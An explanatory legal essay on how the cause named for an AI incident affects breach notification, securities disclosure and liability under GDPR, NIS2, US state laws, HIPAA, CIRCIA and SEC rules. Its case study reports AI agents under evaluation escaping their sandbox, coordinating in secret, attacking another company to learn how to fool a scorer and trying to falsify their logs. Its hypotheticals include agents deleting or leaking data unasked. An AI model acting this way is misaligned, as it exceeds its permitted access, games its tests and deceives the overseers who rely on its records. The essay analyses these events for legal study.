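# How the cause named for an AI incident affects liability and disclosure

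## What a cause label is, and one incident that was given several

A cause label is a party's short description of what caused a harmful event involving an artificial intelligence (AI) system, given to regulators, courts, insurers, investors or the public. Examples are "we suffered a cyberattack" and "the software malfunctioned". Laws and insurance policies attach duties and payments to conditions called triggers, and some triggers depend on what kind of event took place. The label can therefore affect whom a company must notify and how fast, who can sue it and on what legal theory, and whether an insurer pays.

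Four labels cover most AI incidents. "Cyberattack" means that someone deliberately got into or disrupted a computer system without permission. "Malfunction" means that a product or system failed to work as it should, with no hostile act. "Autonomous model action" means one or more steps that an AI model chose without a person's instruction. The usual alternative to these three is "human error or misuse", which means that a person configured, permitted or used the system wrongly.

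An AI incident usually has a chain of causes, and a cause label names one of them. Suppose a retailer sets an AI agent (an AI model connected to tools so it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to tidy its customer database, and the agent deletes half the records. If a stranger hid instructions to delete them in a customer's message, the incident was a cyberattack. If a bug in the connecting software garbled the agent's commands, it was a malfunction. If the model chose deletion as the quickest way to get rid of duplicates, it was an autonomous model action. In each case, an engineer had also given the agent permission to delete live records without asking anyone. Several of these causes can combine. The stranger's message, for example, did damage only because the model followed it and the engineer had given the agent that permission.

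The cause of an incident is easy to confuse with its effect and its attribution. The effect is what the affected party lost, such as records, money or hours of service. Attribution means identifying who did it. A company can often see the effect in its own logs within hours, while attribution takes days and a proper account of the cause takes months. The effect and the attribution can also change independently of each other.

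No official vocabulary settles which label is right. *Responding to AI Incidents*, a presentation by Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll (two lawyers at Mayer Brown and a consultant), sorts incidents under the headings "AI is attacked", "AI/data is misused" and "AI breaks". These headings can overlap. In one example, a self-driving system malfunctions because a third party deliberately altered the road signs. No heading covers a model that works as built but does something nobody asked for. The official definitions that the presentation sets side by side also differ in emphasis. The one from NIST, the US standards institute, centers on authority and defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or that breaks a law or a security policy. The other two center on harm. The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers harm from the "development,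 use or malfunction" of an AI system, and the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to serious harm.

The parties also choose their labels at different times and with different knowledge. The affected party, which suffered the harm, chooses first, when it can see what an intruder touched but may not know who sent it. The developer, which built the model, and the deployer, which put it to work, are often the same company, and they hold the instructions and the records of what the model did. Reporters need a headline the same day. Regulators have to fit the event into the categories of their statutes, and insurers into the wording of a policy. Plaintiffs may take months to choose a label. As Bruder and colleagues point out, the category also determines which staff take charge and which response plan they follow, and investigators may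 struggle to tell malicious activity from an unexpected outcome. A wrong first guess can therefore put the wrong staff and plan in place before anyone corrects it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, 2026, announced that an intruder had got into part of its production infrastructure, the live systems behind the service. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys that its services use. An AI agent system had carried out the whole campaign over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know which model powered the system and had reported the incident to law enforcement.

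In this first account, "autonomous" described how the intruder worked, not whether someone had intended the break-in. Hugging Face wrote of "the attacker's agents" and wondered whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safety limits defeated or one that anybody can download and run without limits. So the label was still cyberattack, with AI as the weapon. The public knew no more on July 20, when Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

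The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was also a Hugging Face customer. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two days later, an alert notified OpenAI of odd activity inside its research network. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology drawn from an OpenAI conference talk, highlights how the company learned the rest. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

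On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models responsible were its own GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and a more capable unreleased model. It had been testing their hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym. For these tests, it had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the filters that block dangerous activity in its public products, relying on an isolated test environment instead. The models got out of that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said that day that they were looking for the solutions to the test.

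The effect on Hugging Face was the same on July 21 as on July 16, but the attribution had changed. The named cause changed with it, because the intrusion was now attributed to a company that had not wanted it to happen. Hugging Face's co-founder Clem Delangue had suspected that a leading AI company was behind it because the agent was so sophisticated. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes him as finding it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!", where "autonomously" now has its stronger sense.

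OpenAI then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine the agents' behavior, and three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased model accounted for around 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

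METR also corrected the usual account of the motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had found a shortcut that produced the correct answer to any task, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got the answer and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI in fact ran no such check, and the shortcut alone would have earned full marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, accepts much of this but still lists the search for solutions as a primary driver.

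The most important finding for the choice of label is that no person told any agent to attack Hugging Face. Each agent was instructed to use one specified weakness in one target program, and warned that it would fail if it used another route. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task, and METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined in anyway. They did so partly because the research might help them cheat and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". However, agents also received assignments from one another, and may have taken those for instructions.

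Many of the agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions to mislead the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That detail matters for state AI laws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already argued that OpenAI might have no duty to report under those laws.

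METR's account has several limits. The team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says that no undisclosed redaction was important to its conclusions. The larger limit is the agreed scope, which covered what the agents did and why, but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how training had produced the behavior. An investigation with that scope can establish in great detail that a model acted autonomously, but it can reveal little about human error. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry should also trace misbehavior to its origins in training and test whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

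### The words each party used

| Who and when | Words | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" | The intruder's means; operator unknown |
| Axios, July 20 | "AI agent behind internal breach" | The same means, now in the place of a culprit |
| OpenAI, July 21 | "security incident during model evaluation"; "unprecedented cyber incident" | The setting and the effect |
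| Fatimah, July 22 | "went rogue and hacked startup" | The models' choice, with a hint of rebellion |
| METR, August 26 | "OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack" | The agents' joint conduct |
| OpenAI, August 26 | "dangerous actions that no human directed" | The models' choice and the missing instruction |

OpenAI's statement of July 21 does not contain the word "rogue". Journalists introduced the word and then attributed it to the company, as in the WNYC headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher interviewed in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, took the framing as an excuse: "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". This is only partly fair to OpenAI, which did say that the models were its own and that it had relaxed their safeguards. But in the statement's passages about the break-in,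 "the models" are the subject of nearly every verb, and the company's decisions are described as test conditions.

Critics soon pointed to a human cause. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, blamed "OpenAI's sloppiness" and argued that such a system is built to get around restrictions. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, compared the models to a dog sent after a ball with the garden gate open. A TechCrunch headline cited in *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* combined human and AI causes, with OpenAI's "human mistake" leading to an "AI-powered hack".

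The best evidence for human error came from OpenAI a month later. As early as late May, one of its teams had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same kind of thing, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI also had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

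The autonomous label is also accurate. People left a way out open, but the models used it knowing that it was off limits. Buckley's comparison to a dog doing what its owner asked was reasonable in July, but METR's report makes it harder to defend, because the task ruled out other routes and the agents could tell that they had gone beyond the task. OpenAI also describes a few agents that looked at the attack, judged it unethical and declined to take part.

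Hugging Face's defenses are another link in the causal chain. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that the company's monitoring put the signs of an attack together but did not raise the alarm loudly enough to wake anyone in time. In the article, the security specialist Kyle Ryan calls the episode "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Hugging Face did not use any such phrase, though its list of repairs includes an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

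Hardly anyone called the incident a "malfunction". Yet it is a reasonable label, because the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and the environment meant to isolate them failed. OpenAI came closest to using it in its technical report, where it described the models' actions as "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test.

The label "cyberattack" fits the incident only in part. From Hugging Face's side, the intrusion had the expected features of an attack, including stolen credentials, unauthorized access and copied data. But the word ordinarily implies that someone acted on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI did. Willison therefore settled on "accidental attack", and the law firm HSF Kramer on "a cyber-attack without a human attacker". The firm also points out that an AI agent is not a legal person, so any civil liability has to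 fall on the people and organizations around it. It can be true that the model caused an incident, but a court would still have to decide which of them is liable.

Each label raises its own questions in each field of law:

| Label | Data-breach notification | Securities disclosure | AI law | Liability | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Did the intruder reach personal data? | Is the attack important enough to investors? | Do AI reporting duties cover attacks by outsiders? | Does the attacker's crime relieve anyone else? | Does cover for security breaches apply? |
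| Malfunction | Can an accident count as a breach? | Is a fault without an intruder a cybersecurity incident? | Did the fault cause harm of the listed kind? | Was the product defective? | Does cover for accidental outages apply? |
| Autonomous model action | Does it matter that no person gained access? | Can a company's own model act without authorization? | Did the model deceive its developer? | Who answers for a step that no person chose? | Is the model an intruder or a faulty system? |
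| Human error or misuse | Did someone expose the data by mistake? | Did the person exceed their authority? | Does a mistake by staff count? | Who was careless, and did it cause the harm? | Does an exclusion for poor security apply? |

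## When a data breach must be notified, whatever caused it

A company that loses control of people's data usually has to tell a regulator, the people concerned, or both. Under most notification laws, that duty depends on what happened to the data, so a theft, a software fault and a misdirected email can all trigger it. Some US laws require notification only if someone acted without authority, and that condition is hard to apply to a company's own AI agent.

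### European law

Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorized disclosure of or access to that data. The controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data, must notify its national data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

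Under GDPR, whether a controller must notify a data breach depends on the risk to the people in the records, not on whether the cause was a crime or a mistake. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, gives examples in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). In one, a burglar steals a USB key that holds an encrypted backup. The controller still has the data and the thief cannot read it, so the controller need not notify anyone. In another, someone mistakenly sends the personal data of a large number of students to a mailing list with more than 1,000 recipients, and the controller must notify the authority. Losing access to data can also put people at risk. A hospital that cannot open critical patient records, even briefly, may have to cancel operations, whether the cause is an attack or a power failure.

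HSF Kramer point out in their analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion that the definition of a data breach has never required a human perpetrator. The organization that suffered the breach also remains answerable for its defenses, because Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk and the authority can examine that security whoever or whatever broke in.

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes "aware", which the EDPB takes to mean a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first spend a short time finding out whether there was a breach, but it must not delay notification to find out why. If an employee loses a USB key with unencrypted data on it, the company must notify even though it may never learn whether anyone read the files, because it has certainly lost the data. In a later summary for businesses, the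 EDPB (2025) advises a controller with limited information to send an initial notification on time and complete it as the investigation goes on. OpenAI's disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's, so under the GDPR a controller in Hugging Face's position would have had to notify before it knew whose agents had broken in.

Controllers must record every breach, including those they need not notify, and the EDPB lists the causes among the things to record. That record can be used against the company later, because the authority can treat poor security as a separate infringement from failing to notify. Failing to notify can itself bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. A controller therefore has good reason to care which cause it records, although no cause will excuse it from notifying.

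EU governments want to loosen these rules and agreed a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the position would extend deadlines and revisit which breaches controllers must notify, but no obligation has changed yet. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would require notification only where the risk is high, so the duty would still depend on a breach's likely effects rather than its cause.

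A second EU law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, covers organizations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It applies to significant incidents, whether or not they involve personal data. Whether an incident is significant depends on effects such as severe disruption of services, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. According to HSF Kramer, the organization must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours, with a final report due within one month.

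NIS2, however, does require the organization to take a position on the cause. Under Article 23, the early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the organization suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and the final report must give the likely root cause. The early warning is due within 24 hours, when the organization knows least. In an incident like the one at Hugging Face, an organization answering honestly at that point would have reported that it suspected a malicious act, and would have had to correct this in later reports.

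### US law

The United States has no general federal breach notification law for ordinary businesses. Each state has its own statute, and most apply when someone without authorization acquires or accesses the kinds of personal data they list.

California law, as reproduced by FindLaw (2025), defines a data breach as "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" that leaves personal information less secure, less private or less reliable. Protected information includes a person's name combined with a Social Security number, medical information, or a card number with its security code. Usernames with passwords also count. A business must notify California residents if "an unauthorized person" has acquired their unencrypted information, or if it reasonably believes so.

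There is an exception for "good faith acquisition of personal information by an employee or agent" for the purposes of the business. It covers, for example, a clerk who opens one customer's file while looking for another's. But it applies only if the information is "not used or subject to further unauthorized disclosure".

California's legislature has since added a deadline. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that since January 1, 2026, businesses have had 30 calendar days from discovering a breach to notify residents, with two exceptions. If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the business must also send the state's attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying residents. The definition of a breach has not changed, according to another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, and California has no harm threshold. A business must therefore notify residents even if it thinks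 the breach will harm no one.

New York's statute, section 899-aa of the General Business Law, covers "unauthorized access to or acquisition of" private information, so a stranger can trigger the notification duty just by viewing a record. But the business need not notify anyone after an "inadvertent disclosure by persons authorized to access private information" if it reasonably determines that misuse or harm is unlikely. The cause a business names can directly decide whether it must notify in few other places in notification law. Here, it may qualify for the exemption if it can call the event a mistake by authorized staff, but not if it calls the event an attack.

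A separate federal rule for health data, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors. It defines a breach as an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information "in a manner not permitted" by HIPAA's privacy rules that compromises the information's security or privacy. Any event not permitted by the privacy rules is presumed to be a breach unless the organization can show a low probability that the information has been compromised. The organization must weigh what kind of information was involved, who received it, whether anyone viewed or acquired it, and how far the risk has since been reduced. It must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. The cause has little effect on whether notice is required, though a narrow exception covers staff who look at a record unintentionally,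 in good faith and within the scope of their authority.

The federal bank regulators have gone furthest in ignoring the cause. Their rule, as quoted by the Texas Bankers Association, defines a computer-security incident as any event that does "actual harm" to the secrecy, accuracy or availability of a computer system or the data in it. A bank must report an incident only if it has materially disrupted the bank's operations or is reasonably likely to. The bank must do so within 36 hours of determining that such an incident has occurred, according to the official summary in Justia's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation November 23, 2021* (2021).

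A failed system upgrade can require a bank to notify its regulator, just as a hack can. *Requirements for Notifying Primary Federal Regulators About Computer-Security Incidents*, in the Federal Reserve's periodical for community banks, lists both a hack that disables a bank's operations for an extended period and a failed upgrade that locks out customers and employees as reportable incidents. The bank has 36 hours to report either one. The rule was still in force in July 2026, when Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasted it with the regulators' own unenforceable promise to tell banks within 72 hours about breaches at the regulators.

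The last US regime is not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, will require many companies in 16 critical sectors to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies will have 72 hours to report after they reasonably believe a covered incident has occurred, and 24 hours after paying a ransom. CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for finalizing it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

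The proposed rule takes some account of cause, because it applies only to a "cyber incident", which Congress defined as an occurrence that jeopardizes information or an information system "without lawful authority". Within that limit, the criteria are based on impact. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) lists four: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious effect on safety and resilience, a significant disruption of operations, and a significant compromise through a third party. Under the proposal, the first three count "regardless of cause".

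That phrase probably excludes many accidents. If a power company's own engineers install a faulty update and shut down its control room, the company would probably not have to report the outage under CIRCIA, however bad it was, because the engineers were authorized to install the update. A bank with the same problem would have to report it within 36 hours.

The final rule could change which incidents count as "substantial". In February 2026, CISA asked for examples of incidents that should not qualify (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026), after companies complained that the proposal would flood the agency with minor reports. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* points out that the draft is not public, so nobody outside government knows how far CISA has revised the definition.

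CISA revised its current reporting form in November 2026. According to Mascellino, the form covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. A company whose own AI agent has leaked data would probably have to choose "insider threat", even though the agent is software.

### Three ways to lose the same records

Suppose a retailer has customers in France, California and New York, and stores each customer's name, card number and security code without encryption.

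**A hacker steals the records.** The drafters of notification laws had this case in mind. The retailer must notify the French authority, its customers in California and New York, and probably its French customers too, since stolen card details expose them to fraud. If the records were patient files, HIPAA would apply. Even here, calling the incident a cyberattack would not determine every notification duty. A bank that lost the same records while its services ran normally might owe no notice under the 36-hour rule, because that rule depends on disruption. NIS2 and CIRCIA would apply only if the company were in a covered sector and the effects were serious enough.

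**A software fault exposes the records.** An error in the website's code lets any logged-in customer open any other customer's account page. A very similar EDPB example involves a company that hosts websites for others. In the EDPB's view, the hosting company must alert its clients without undue delay, and the clients must then notify the authority. But if there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, a notifiable breach may not have occurred, and the flaw is then a matter of poor security under Article 32.

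The difference between exposing data and having it taken matters more under state law. In California, the retailer has to notify only if it reasonably believes that an unauthorized person acquired the data, and it could argue that a customer who glanced at a stranger's page acquired nothing. That argument would fail in New York, where unauthorized access is enough to require notice. In both states, the server log is the important evidence. The retailer gains little by calling the event a malfunction, because a curious customer who used the flaw still had no authorization to see someone else's card number.

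Under CIRCIA, a covered company could argue that the faulty code was its own lawful work. CISA could answer that the customers who opened other people's accounts acted without lawful authority.

**The retailer's own AI agent sends the records to an outsider.** The retailer has given the agent an email account and a login to the customer database, and told it to resolve a billing discrepancy. The agent emails the whole customer file to an outside accountant for help with the discrepancy. No person told it to do this, and nobody stole a password.

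The retailer could argue that nothing unauthorized took place. It issued the login itself, the agent used it for the retailer's business, and the agent's permissions allowed it both to read the file and to send email. On this view, the retailer sent the file itself, using the agent as a tool, and a company's access to its own systems can't be unauthorized. The GDPR gives this argument some support because it defines a personal data breach as a breach of security. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)* explains that processing personal data without a legal basis infringes the regulation but does not necessarily cause a data breach if there is no security incident. The retailer might therefore have broken the law by sharing the data and still have no breach to notify.

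This argument wrongly treats everything the agent was able to do as something the retailer had allowed. A payroll clerk can usually email the whole payroll to a friend, but that doesn't make it authorized. In the EDPB's mailing-list example, the sender was presumably allowed to open the student records, yet the university or school must still notify the breach. The EDPB also notes that security incidents include those arising "from internal processing that breach security principles", so there need not be an outside attacker. If the facts are unclear, the doubt counts against the retailer because, according to the law firm Freshfields, companies bear the burden of proving that an event was not a personal data breach.

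Under the GDPR, then, the retailer should expect to notify. Its better argument against notifying is that the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, in which case the retailer only has to record it. The customers may be no worse off if the email went to an accountant who is bound by professional secrecy, reports it at once and deletes the file.

The case is closer under California law. The retailer would cite the exception for good-faith acquisition by "an employee or agent". "Agent" has its older legal meaning here, someone who acts on another's behalf, which may not cover software. A court might still reach the same result by treating the software as the retailer's tool, so that the retailer was only reading its own files. But that would excuse only the reading, and the accountant also acquired the data. The retailer must notify if he is "an unauthorized person".

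Whether he is depends on what the retailer had authorized. The retailer could argue that it chose him through its agent, much as a company is often bound by an employee's choice of supplier. That argument is plausible if the agent had instructions to consult outside professionals when it needed them, weak if nobody had considered the possibility, and hopeless if the instructions ruled out sharing customer data. This creates a perverse incentive to give vague instructions, because a retailer that set clear limits has plainly suffered an unauthorized disclosure, while one that didn't can claim that nothing was off limits. However, a European authority might well treat the vague instructions as a security failing in their own right.

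In New York, the retailer would want to use the exemption for inadvertent disclosure by authorized persons. But an AI agent may not be a "person" under the statute, and the disclosure may not have been inadvertent, since the agent picked the recipient and attached the file on purpose. The retailer would reply that the business's intent is what matters under the statute, and that the business did not intend the disclosure. Even if it won on both points, it would still have to reasonably determine that misuse was unlikely.

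HIPAA avoids most of the dispute over what counts as "unauthorized". If a disclosed file held patient records, the question would be whether the privacy rules permitted the disclosure, and who or what sent the file would hardly matter. The dispute would return under CIRCIA, because its phrase "without lawful authority" raises the same problem.

Two changes to the facts would make the agent case easier. If the accountant had tricked the agent with instructions hidden in an invoice, he would plainly be an unauthorized person, and the case would be much like the hacker's. There would be no breach if a manager had told the agent to send the accountant the file under a proper contract. So the retailer needs to preserve the agent's instructions and logs, which are the best evidence of what the retailer had authorized.

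The label can also delay the notice. If an engineer files the agent's email as a software bug, days may pass before anyone asks whether personal data left the company. Under the GDPR, the EDPB expects a controller to act on the first alert. If the controller is slow to investigate and a breach did occur, the authority may treat the delay as a failure to notify. If an outside vendor runs the agent and handles the data on the retailer's behalf, the vendor must tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay and need not assess the risk first.

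The table sets out how far the label matters under each law.

| Law | Trigger | Clock | Does the label matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Breach of security affecting personal data, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness | Hardly; accidents count, but there must be a breach of security |
| NIS2 | Significant incident at a covered organization | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within one month | Not for the trigger, but the early warning must indicate a suspected malicious act |
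| California | Unauthorized acquisition of listed personal data | 30 days from discovery | Yes, where it is unclear what the company authorized |
| New York | Unauthorized access to or acquisition of listed personal data | 30 days from discovery | Yes; a low-risk mistake by authorized persons is exempt |
| HIPAA | Use or disclosure of health data that the privacy rules do not permit | 60 days from discovery | Rarely |
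| US bank rule | Actual harm to systems or data that materially disrupts the bank, or is likely to | 36 hours from the bank's determination | No; a failed upgrade can count |
| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | Substantial cyber incident "without lawful authority" | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from a ransom payment | Probably; a purely internal accident may fall outside |

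## What US public companies must tell investors

Breach notification laws protect the people whose records a company holds, while securities law protects investors, who may need to hear about an incident that exposes no personal data, such as one that stops every factory for a week. Since December 2023, most US public companies have had to report a material cybersecurity incident, meaning one that is important to investors, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. Companies use this form to announce important events between their quarterly and annual reports. They have four business days to file after deciding that an incident is material. A company that calls the event a malfunction may hope to avoid that deadline and mention it in the next quarterly report instead.

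### What counts as a cybersecurity incident

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, defines a cybersecurity incident in Item 106(a) of Regulation S-K, its main set of rules on what company filings must contain. A cybersecurity incident is an "unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones, on or through a company's information systems that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or the information in them.

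The phrase **"unauthorized occurrence"** in the SEC's rule is broader than the "unauthorized person" of California's breach law, because an occurrence need not involve a person. The word "unauthorized" is harder to apply to a malfunction, and one commenter on the draft asked whether the rule covered accidents such as chance technology outages. In its adopting release, the SEC (2023) kept the word but explained that, in general, "an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence", even with no confirmed malicious activity, so a malfunction can qualify.

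That answer is incomplete, partly because it appears in the SEC's explanation of the rule and not in the rule itself. The commenter had asked about outages, but the SEC's example was an easy case in which a company accidentally exposes customer data to people without permission to see it. A company whose systems crash because of a faulty software update, as many did in July 2024 after an update from the security firm CrowdStrike, could still argue that everyone involved was authorized to do what they did. The SEC's general statement counts against that argument, so relying on the argument would be risky.

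The SEC added the words "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" so that companies could not ignore a string of small events. If an AI agent leaked a few customer files every day for a month, the leaks together could be material even if no single leak was.

**"Information systems"** are electronic resources that the company owns or uses. The SEC refused to limit the definition to systems under the company's control, because a company could then escape the rule by contracting out all its computing. A company that runs its AI agent on a vendor's servers must therefore consider incidents on those servers too.

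The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident uses the word **"jeopardizes,"** so it covers incidents that create a danger of harm. Many commenters wanted the definition to require actual harm, but the SEC replied that harm can come later, as when a thief steals a company's designs and sells them over the following years. In *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*, the law firm Hunton expects the SEC to read the word as broadly as it can. A broad reading adds little to what companies must report in practice, since they have to report only material incidents.

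### Materiality and the four business days

Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important in deciding whether to invest. This test comes from Supreme Court cases about securities in general, and the SEC declined to write a separate test for cybersecurity or set a dollar threshold. The SEC expects companies to consider effects on their operations, finances, brand and customer relationships, including delayed effects. The same incident may be material for one company and not for another.

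The cause can change the result of this test, although it is not a separate part of it. Shareholders will probably worry less about a day-long outage caused by a burnt-out power supply than about one caused by an intruder who may still have access.

The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. If a company discovers an intrusion on a Monday and decides on Thursday that it is material, the filing is due the following Wednesday. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". As Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* explains, a company may know enough to decide before it has all the facts, for example when someone has taken a large quantity of particularly important data. The US Attorney General can delay disclosure that would pose a substantial risk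 to national security or public safety.

The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or likely impact. Item 1.05 does not list the cause separately. A company will often have to say something about the cause to explain the incident's nature, but it can file while still investigating.

### Item 8.01 and the ordinary reports

A company can also announce an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, "Other Events", which has no deadline. When Item 1.05 was new, many companies used it for incidents they had not determined to be material. JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates* counts 26 initial filings under Item 1.05 through December 2024. Only the last of them, from a restaurant company that had lost its online ordering, reported a material impact on both operations and finances.

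On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 8.01 rather than Item 1.05 for cybersecurity incidents that were immaterial or that they had not yet assessed. As quoted in Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), he acknowledged that Item 1.05 "does not expressly prohibit voluntary filings" but pointed out that its title is "Material Cybersecurity Incidents". If a company later finds such an incident material, it must still file under Item 1.05 within four business days.

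Companies followed Gerding's advice. According to a tracker kept by the law firm Debevoise and cited in *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), 26 companies had used the mandatory Item 1.05 as of February 11, 2025, and 28 had used Item 8.01 since his statement. By May 21, 2026, the totals were 29 and 50, with five companies in both groups, according to ComplianceHub.wiki's *SEC cybersecurity 8-K disclosure two-year tracker 2026* (2026).

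Few voluntary filings lead to mandatory ones. ComplianceHub.wiki suggests that the incidents may have been minor, or that companies may be using their discretion generously when they judge materiality. The totals cannot show which explanation is right, and they leave out companies that filed nothing.

If an event is not a cybersecurity incident, Item 1.05 does not apply, however much money the company loses. The company may still have to discuss the event in its quarterly or annual report, as a risk to the business, a reason for weaker results or the subject of a lawsuit, but an outage on April 2 might first appear in a report filed in August. Stock exchanges also expect listed companies to release important news promptly, so a company that called a serious outage a malfunction could not safely stay silent until then. It would, however, avoid Item 1.05's fixed deadline and list of required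 details.

### CB Financial and the unauthorized AI tool

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the first Item 1.05 filing about unauthorized use of AI came from the parent company of Community Bank, a small bank in Pennsylvania. The parent, CB Financial Services, reported in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that the bank had learned on May 5, 2026, of "an internal incident" in which customer information was handled with "an unauthorized artificial intelligence-based software application". The disclosed information included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. The company decided on May 7 that the incident was material and filed the report on May 11, two business days later.

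The company judged the incident material because of "the volume and sensitive nature" of the information. It did so even though the incident had not disrupted the bank's operations, payment systems or customers' access to their accounts, and the company expected no material effect on its finances. Ervine (2026) concludes from this case, in *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for ‘Shadow AI’*, that Item 1.05 can apply without an outside attacker, a system intrusion or a material financial loss.

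In CB Financial Services' carefully worded filing, "internal" rules out an outside attack, and "unauthorized" describes the application, not the person who used it. The company never mentioned an employee and said it was still investigating the root cause. The law firm Wilson Sonsini added the suggestion of human error, writing that the user was "presumably" an employee trying to work more efficiently. That is the most likely explanation, but readers of the filing could not tell whether the bank had failed to train its staff, the bank had failed to block the tool, or someone had ignored clear rules.

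The filing also shows that two federal rules can treat the same event differently. The bank regulators' 36-hour rule requires notice only if an incident disrupts the bank or is likely to, so an incident like this one might not have triggered it. Investors still learned about it because the SEC's test depends on whether an incident matters to them.

### When a company's own agent deletes its data

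Suppose the retailer whose AI agent deleted half its customer records to remove duplicates is a public company. The agent had permission to delete live records, but nobody had told it to delete these.

Most of the definition is easy to apply. The database is one of the retailer's information systems even if it is on a rented server, and the deletion plainly endangered the integrity and availability of the records. A good backup would not change that, but it might make the loss too small to matter to shareholders.

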